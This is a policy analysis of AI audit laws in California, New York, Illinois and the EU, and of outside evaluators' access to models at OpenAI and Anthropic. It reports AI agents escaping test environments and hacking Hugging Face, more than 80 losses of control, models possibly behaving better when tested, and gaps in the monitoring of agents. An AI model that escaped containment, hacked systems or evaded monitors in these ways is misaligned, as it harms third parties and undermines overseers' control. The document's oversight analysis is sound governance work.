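| Restricted access | The report must describe gaps in the evidence and access | The law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client |
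| Shopping for a lenient auditor | None | A developer can drop an auditor and hire another |

Legislators removed a rule from AB 1405 that would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with a client within 12 months after the audit.

Evaluators already feel pressure from developers, even without a promise of payment for a good result. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who worked on both laws, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

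Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. This would break the link between a particular finding and a particular fee. But a pool that covered only fees would still leave evaluators dependent on developers for access to models and computing power, which developers can give or withhold. For example, METR's investigation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which the company supplied for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

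The November proposals would do more. Developers could not shop for auditors if the state assigned them, and they could not keep a bad report to themselves if regulators received the unredacted findings. However, the experts' proposal to fund a public computing service through a surcharge on audit fees could work against the others. If the surcharge rises with the fee and developers still choose their auditors, it will widen the price gap between thorough and cursory audits.

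People who study audits also disagree about whether requiring them by law improves them. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Both could be right, since a law can make more companies undergo audits while also making audits less thorough.

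### What developers have done so far

There is no evidence yet on how developers behave under these laws. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. California has not yet published the criteria for becoming an IVO. So far, developers have made promises and tried to shape the rules.

After several cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026, the heads of leading companies committed to independent evaluations. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators employee-like access, as NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports.

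OpenAI supports mandatory audits, but its proposal would leave developers considerable control. According to Fathom's account of the company's policy blueprint, a developer would hire its own auditor, the federal testing body would set the audit method but not the required safety outcome, and the government would advise on a dangerous release but could not block it. Mandatory audits could therefore have little effect on the decision to release a model.

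Anthropic's position has been less consistent. In June it called for licensed evaluators, shared funding and safeguards to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. It also said the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found it unacceptably risky. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence under this bill, and that the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

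The draft bill would have dropped the licensing that Anthropic had publicly supported four months earlier. This doesn't prove that the company's June statement was insincere, because the draft may have been an opening offer or a guess at what Congress would accept. But a company can gain goodwill by supporting strict audits in general and still lobby for rules that would cost it less.

Fathom also counts Google DeepMind among the companies moving towards independent verification. It cites a statement from the company's head of frontier policy that calls for flexible standards and expertise from beyond any single laboratory. The statement is compatible with IVOs but doesn't commit the company to hiring one.

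California's register will eventually give researchers a list of auditors, their methods and the laws they work under, but not their clients or audits. To find out whether developers are shopping for lenient verifiers, the state would also need a confidential record of every audit contract, including those that a developer ended before the verifier finished its report.

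## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

Auditors need a standard, and California's new rules for AI auditors don't supply one for safety. California, New York and Illinois have separate laws that use the developer's own safety framework as the standard. The developer decides what to promise, and the state can fine it for breaking those promises. Lawmakers therefore don't have to write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, but the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less.

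### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then amended it to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the only one of the three laws that requires audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
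| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year |

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must have a framework. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

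*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. It could write that it uses outside assessors when its managers think this would help, and the law would then hold it to that statement.

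New York's version, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is slightly stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. A court could decide that a single vague sentence isn't detailed, but a long description of a weak safeguard would still qualify.

With each new model, developers must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. They may not make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their framework, though there is an exception for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The laws don't define what counts as an adequate justification.

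California and New York had both considered tougher rules. A California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030 and had a revenue threshold of $100 million. New York's fines were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The thresholds leave developers some room to avoid coverage, because outsiders usually can't see how much computing power a company used. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify. The problem may matter less as models grow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

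### Why a company might promise less

Suppose a developer has promised two weeks of outside testing before every release. Then a rival product launches, and waiting two weeks would cost the developer $20 million in sales. It could skip the tests and say nothing, but it would lose $10 million in business if anyone found out. Or it could openly change its promise to testing "where appropriate" and lose $2 million from the bad publicity.

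Suppose also that outsiders would discover a broken promise 10% of the time without a law and 50% of the time with one, because the law requires reports and protects employees who speak up. The law adds a fine of $1 million.

| Choice (expected cost in millions of dollars) | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Break it quietly | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Weaken it openly | 2.0 | 2.0 |

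The company skips the tests with or without the law. With the law, though, it openly weakens its promise instead of quietly breaking it, so customers and lawmakers at least learn about the skipped tests.

Higher fines for breaking the promise would not make the company keep it. With New York's original fine of $10 million, breaking the promise would cost the company $10 million on average, but weakening it would still cost only $2 million. The company would keep its promise only if both alternatives cost more than $20 million, and none of the three laws sets a penalty for weakening a framework. A legal minimum would remove the cheapest option by preventing the company from weakening its promise below that level.

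Josephine Schwab, a researcher on AI governance, similarly argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's law rewards companies for writing frameworks they are unlikely to violate, which may do little to reduce catastrophic risk. Even specific commitments can have this problem. For example, a company can keep a promise to publish a safety report every March without making any model safer.

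Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, sees the same danger in model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers publish evidence that their models follow the spec, but warns that this could lead developers to write vaguer specs or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. Chan adds that a developer might still work on those behaviours privately and announce them once it succeeds. If the same is true of safety frameworks, a weaker document would not always mean weaker safeguards.

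Developers also have reasons to make a specific promise and keep it. A bank or a government department may pay more for a model whose developer commits to particular tests, and safety researchers may prefer to work for that developer. In the example, suppose the company also had a $40 million government contract that it would lose if it weakened the promise or was caught breaking it. With the law, weakening the promise would cost $42 million and breaking it quietly would cost $25.5 million on average, so the company would do the tests. Without the law, breaking it quietly would cost only $5 million on average, so the company would still skip the tests. The effect of these laws therefore depends partly on whether customers read the frameworks.

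### How the frameworks have changed

OpenAI faced the first public accusation under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

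OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that the critics had misread it. In the safety report published with the model, the company said that it needed these safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

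| | Condition for the extra safeguards |
|---|---|
| The framework, as the Midas Project read it | High cybersecurity risk |
| The safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex | High cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified it before the release. By OpenAI's account, it only explained an existing rule. If its critics are right, the company weakened a promise when keeping it became burdensome, and did so in a report on one model. A court might then have to decide whether this was a material change that OpenAI should have published and justified as a change to the framework.

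This dispute shows how an unclear promise can protect a company even if nobody wrote it with the law in mind. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and nobody has announced a penalty.

Anthropic made a larger and more open change in the same month. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities, even if competitors carried on. Version 3 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's main stated reason was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said some of the strongest safeguards would need action by the whole industry or by governments. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and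 adds regular public reports on risk.

There is little evidence that SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, caused the change. Anthropic's explanation was about competition and would make sense without any law. The company had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, so the promise to pause may never have been legally enforceable.

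Developers were also weakening their promises before any of these laws existed. In April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition is enough to explain that change, and may be enough to explain the later ones.

The laws' influence is clearest in how developers organise their documents. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, which OpenAI had endorsed, the company released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three state laws. The laws shaped this document, but a company can write a document to match a law without changing how it tests its models.

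Comparing developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold would give better evidence. Researchers could remove the names and dates from old and new frameworks and ask experts to grade how demanding each promise is. If the laws weaken promises, the grades should fall more among companies above the threshold. There are probably too few frontier developers for a firm conclusion, and the smaller ones may copy the larger ones' frameworks.

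### What a compliance reviewer would examine

In a third-party compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, expect such reviews to increase compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that a reviewer could leak sensitive information, that the company has to spend money and staff time, and that a bad result could damage its reputation. They think practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

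Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a review into six questions and suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. Illinois has now answered all six in law. The table is based on the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Question | Answer in Illinois | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
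| Who conducts the review? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though not according to the result |
| What can the reviewer see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | It can ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | By reporting whether the developer "substantially complied" and explaining material deviations | It wrote most of the standard |
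| What do outsiders learn? | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | It makes the redactions, for example to protect trade secrets |
| How do the findings affect development? | The auditor recommends improvements | It doesn't have to delay a release |
| When does the review take place? | Every year | It can release models between audits |

These rules guard against leaks better than they guard against a lenient auditor. Letting auditors read documents only on the developer's premises protects its secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare hundreds of pages of test records. State officials receive a redacted report, so they may not be able to tell whether the auditor examined the most sensitive evidence.

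It isn't clear who will do the audits. In a Korea Times opinion article, James and Chase Malackowski point out that Illinois requires no licence, register or professional board for these auditors. The large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation but have to add expertise on frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they usually test models and don't certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a new auditing profession.

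The law's ban on financial interests may also be hard to apply. It clearly rules out an evaluator that owns shares in a developer, but it may not rule out one that depends on the developer for free computing power, even though that dependence could have a similar effect on the evaluator's judgement.

Illinois's law avoids one of the main problems with New York City's hiring law, under which a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois authorities, who must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Anyone can therefore see when a company on the list hasn't published an audit. A developer can still stay off the list by not filing, for which the fine is $1,000 a day, but few companies of this size could do so unnoticed.

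Even an honest and well-informed auditor would be limited by what the framework requires. If a company promises to give its models "appropriate" cybersecurity tests and runs one easy test, the auditor might have to report that it complied. Schwab would therefore add three tasks to the compliance audit. The auditor would repeat the company's tests to check its results, attack the safeguards to see whether they hold, and judge whether the framework is adequate. The last task is the hardest because there is no agreed standard for an adequate framework, so Schwab wants the regulator to write minimum criteria.

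A vague framework also becomes more valuable to the developer once someone audits it. In the earlier example, without the government contract, an auditor who raised the chance of discovering a broken promise from 50% to 90% would raise the expected cost of breaking it from $5.5 million to $9.9 million. The company would be even less likely to cheat, but no more likely to do the promised tests. Illinois developers have until 2028 to revise their frameworks before the first audits, so researchers should save copies of the current versions now.

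### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more influence over what a developer promises. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

The code also lets developers write their own frameworks and decide which levels of risk they will accept. But they have to justify these decisions to the European Commission's AI Office, which can object that a framework is inadequate. Under the three American state laws, an attorney general can do little about a framework they think is too weak, as long as the developer describes it honestly and follows it.

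The code's safety chapter requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model, with two exceptions. The developer doesn't need them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. A developer whose search fails must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

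The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could use it to avoid hiring one by offering a low fee or poor access and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office would need to see the terms of the offer and the applications to judge whether the search was genuine.

Developers must also give the AI Office any model specs they have. Chan notes that developers probably have to document whether models follow the parts of a spec that relate to serious risks, such as a rule against manipulating people. They probably have no such duty for other parts, such as a rule that the model should obey the law.

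Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it gave up an accepted way of showing that it does.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times what California can demand for one violation of SB 53.

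Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which could put tests of unreleased models outside the Commission's authority. The investigations could therefore determine whether the Act covers the testing in which these incidents happened.

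### Complaints and lawsuits

New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect yet. Press accounts of the lawsuits against OpenAI mention no claim under SB 53, and the plaintiffs have relied on older, more general laws.

| Who acted | When | Law | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, in a public accusation | February 2026 | SB 53 | The release of GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Florida's attorney general | June 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance | Harm to ChatGPT users |
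| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit | September 2026 | California's Unfair Competition Law and its anti-hacking law | The attack on Hugging Face |
| California's attorney general | November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents |

Florida's case concerns what ChatGPT said to users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes allegations about a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

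In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

SB 53's definitions help to explain the gap. Most of the incidents developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether a cybersecurity test counts as that kind of test.

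The state could also use SB 53 if OpenAI had promised in its framework to contain its agents and then broken that promise. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that models get around its oversight. But the company's liability depends on what it wrote, so a firm promise to cut test systems off from the internet would give the attorney general a much better case than a promise to use suitable precautions.

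The non-profit that sued first was not a victim of the Hugging Face hack but claims a right to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It wants a court to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. The group could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

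California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about the safety of its tests and created a public nuisance by running them without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has this problem, and that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe. No court has ruled on the allegations.

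International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be far higher if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works.

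A court order to change the company's practices could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of AI agents and other safeguards. Unlike SB 53, such an order would impose duties that the company did not write and can't revise by itself.

The case could also give developers another reason to promise less. Bonta argues in part that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive, and a company that says less is harder to accuse of deception. This incentive comes from ordinary consumer law, so it would remain if California repealed SB 53.

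The other benefit Ho expects from a lawsuit is a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. Those documents might show how OpenAI's lawyers and engineers chose the wording of its safety promises, and whether they discussed SB 53 at the time. The public may never see them if the two sides settle before a trial.

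## Outside evaluators at frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but none of the three laws gives outsiders a right to test a model before its release. Evaluators have done such tests only because developers invited them. These evaluators can examine unreleased models and internal records that no public scorecard covers, but the developer decides what they can access and for how long, and it doesn't have to invite them again.

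### Who tests the models

METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether people could lose control of the models. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Governments also test models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works under voluntary agreements with developers and has concentrated on national security since 2025.

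The private evaluators started informally. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early statement in which METR said it had piloted some tests with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangements or promises of access. By 2026, according to METR, its work included a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a three-week exercise in which one employee looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents.

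The access evaluators need depends on the question they are asking. It ranges from black-box access, which shows them only the model's answers, to white-box access, which includes its weights, training data and development records.

When a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, a black-box tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is only withholding it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away. In early voluntary tests, Google DeepMind gave outsiders, including the UK institute, a model with its safety training and filters in place and didn't let them retrain it. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

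Developers usually set the terms of outside evaluations in private contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

Money and timing limit the tests too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws, but information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. The attack on Hugging Face supports their case, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test.

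### The promises of September 2026

After that attack, and after researchers left Anthropic with public warnings about AI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

Evaluators responded with their own conditions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asks for full editorial control and openness about the terms of access. It would bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings or having other significant business with the developer. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published a list four days later with four areas for testing and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor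 publishes them.

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to a board committee. None of these steps requires a company to publish the findings or delay a release.

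The accord was still a change for the administration. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development.

The companies added deadlines on 3 December, agreeing to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

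A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards to audit, and it writes those standards itself. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could release several models before the first audit ends and still meet its commitment.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

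Around the time of the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that the company had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

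The researchers dispute this. In an account quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

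OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. If Korbak received no details, his former colleagues don't know which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. CNBC (2026) quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. But Balesni is a party to the dispute, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested his claim.

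The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### What the evaluators were offered

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, because it can't make all the relevant information public. METR was the first to get this new access from Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms of these arrangements differ a great deal.

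| Evaluator and host | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
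| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can redact it, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks, according to a person familiar with them. METR can now tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, but it can't reveal the redacted text.

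OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on every request for further access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

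If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's terms, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody was monitoring a group of AI agents one weekend, Apollo must find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. This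 rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but when the records are incomplete, it also lets OpenAI control whether Apollo can publish the claims OpenAI would least like to confirm.

Transluce's restriction on internal-only models has a similar drawback. If Hobbhahn is right that much of the danger comes before release, the public will learn least about the most important models. OpenAI's safety and security committee, an independent committee of its foundation's board, will get the full report.

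### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence each of these reports deserves. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | The best existing practice |
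| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the result | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says it monitors all the AI agents inside the company. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitoring software and accept the company's list of where it runs. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare that list with computing records and ask engineers about exceptions. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company had no hidden computers and had not altered the records.

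On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2, because six people with access to internal systems can verify much of what the company tells them. Transluce's pilot looks nearer to AAL-1, because it covers one set of tests in six weeks and OpenAI selects the material. Apollo's arrangement falls somewhere between the two, since Apollo will examine training, testing and internal use but depends on OpenAI for much of the evidence. These placements are rough, and nobody has formally graded any of the arrangements.

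Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper, and their organisations would gain work if developers adopted the scale. The scale still helps readers, because without it "independently evaluated" could mean six weeks of access to selected files or a year of access to nearly everything.

### Security as a reason to limit access

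Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict what outsiders see. Each evaluator with deep access is another organisation that a foreign intelligence service could attack to steal a model. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what an evaluator learns
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
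- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

They rate the severity of each risk under six types of access, ranging from sending the model questions to using the developer's computing infrastructure. A developer can then choose a protection that fits the risk. An evaluator who only sends questions may need little more than a secure key that expires on time, while one who examines the weights might have to work on the developer's premises.

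The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from counts of actual incidents. Google, which supported the project, has an interest as a developer in drawing attention to the dangers of access. The paper also leaves out government testers, whose work carries risks too. During a UK test in July 2026, for example, a model attacked a real software project.

Evaluators face attacks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

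According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers within METR who are directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

Security can justify rules about where evaluators work and whether they may copy files. It's a much weaker reason to control their conclusions, because they can report that monitoring is inadequate without telling an attacker how to evade it. Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But a company that wants to hide an embarrassing fact can often describe it as confidential, and readers of the redacted report can't judge whether it is.

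Evaluators who work on the developer's premises and use the company's devices may be unable to hide which files they open, so the company could learn what they suspect before the investigation is finished.

### Changes after an outside finding

The two government institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release, as the first section described. When a developer repairs a specific flaw after a tester reports it, the test is the most likely cause. Such a repair is stronger evidence that testing affects developers than a general improvement over the same period.

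A broader change followed at OpenAI. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents. The same month, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

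METR's review probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to extend its monitoring, since the review dealt with the same monitoring. But OpenAI had strong reasons to do so anyway after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody knows what it would have done without the review. Wider monitoring also doesn't guarantee that the company catches more misbehaviour or acts on what it finds.

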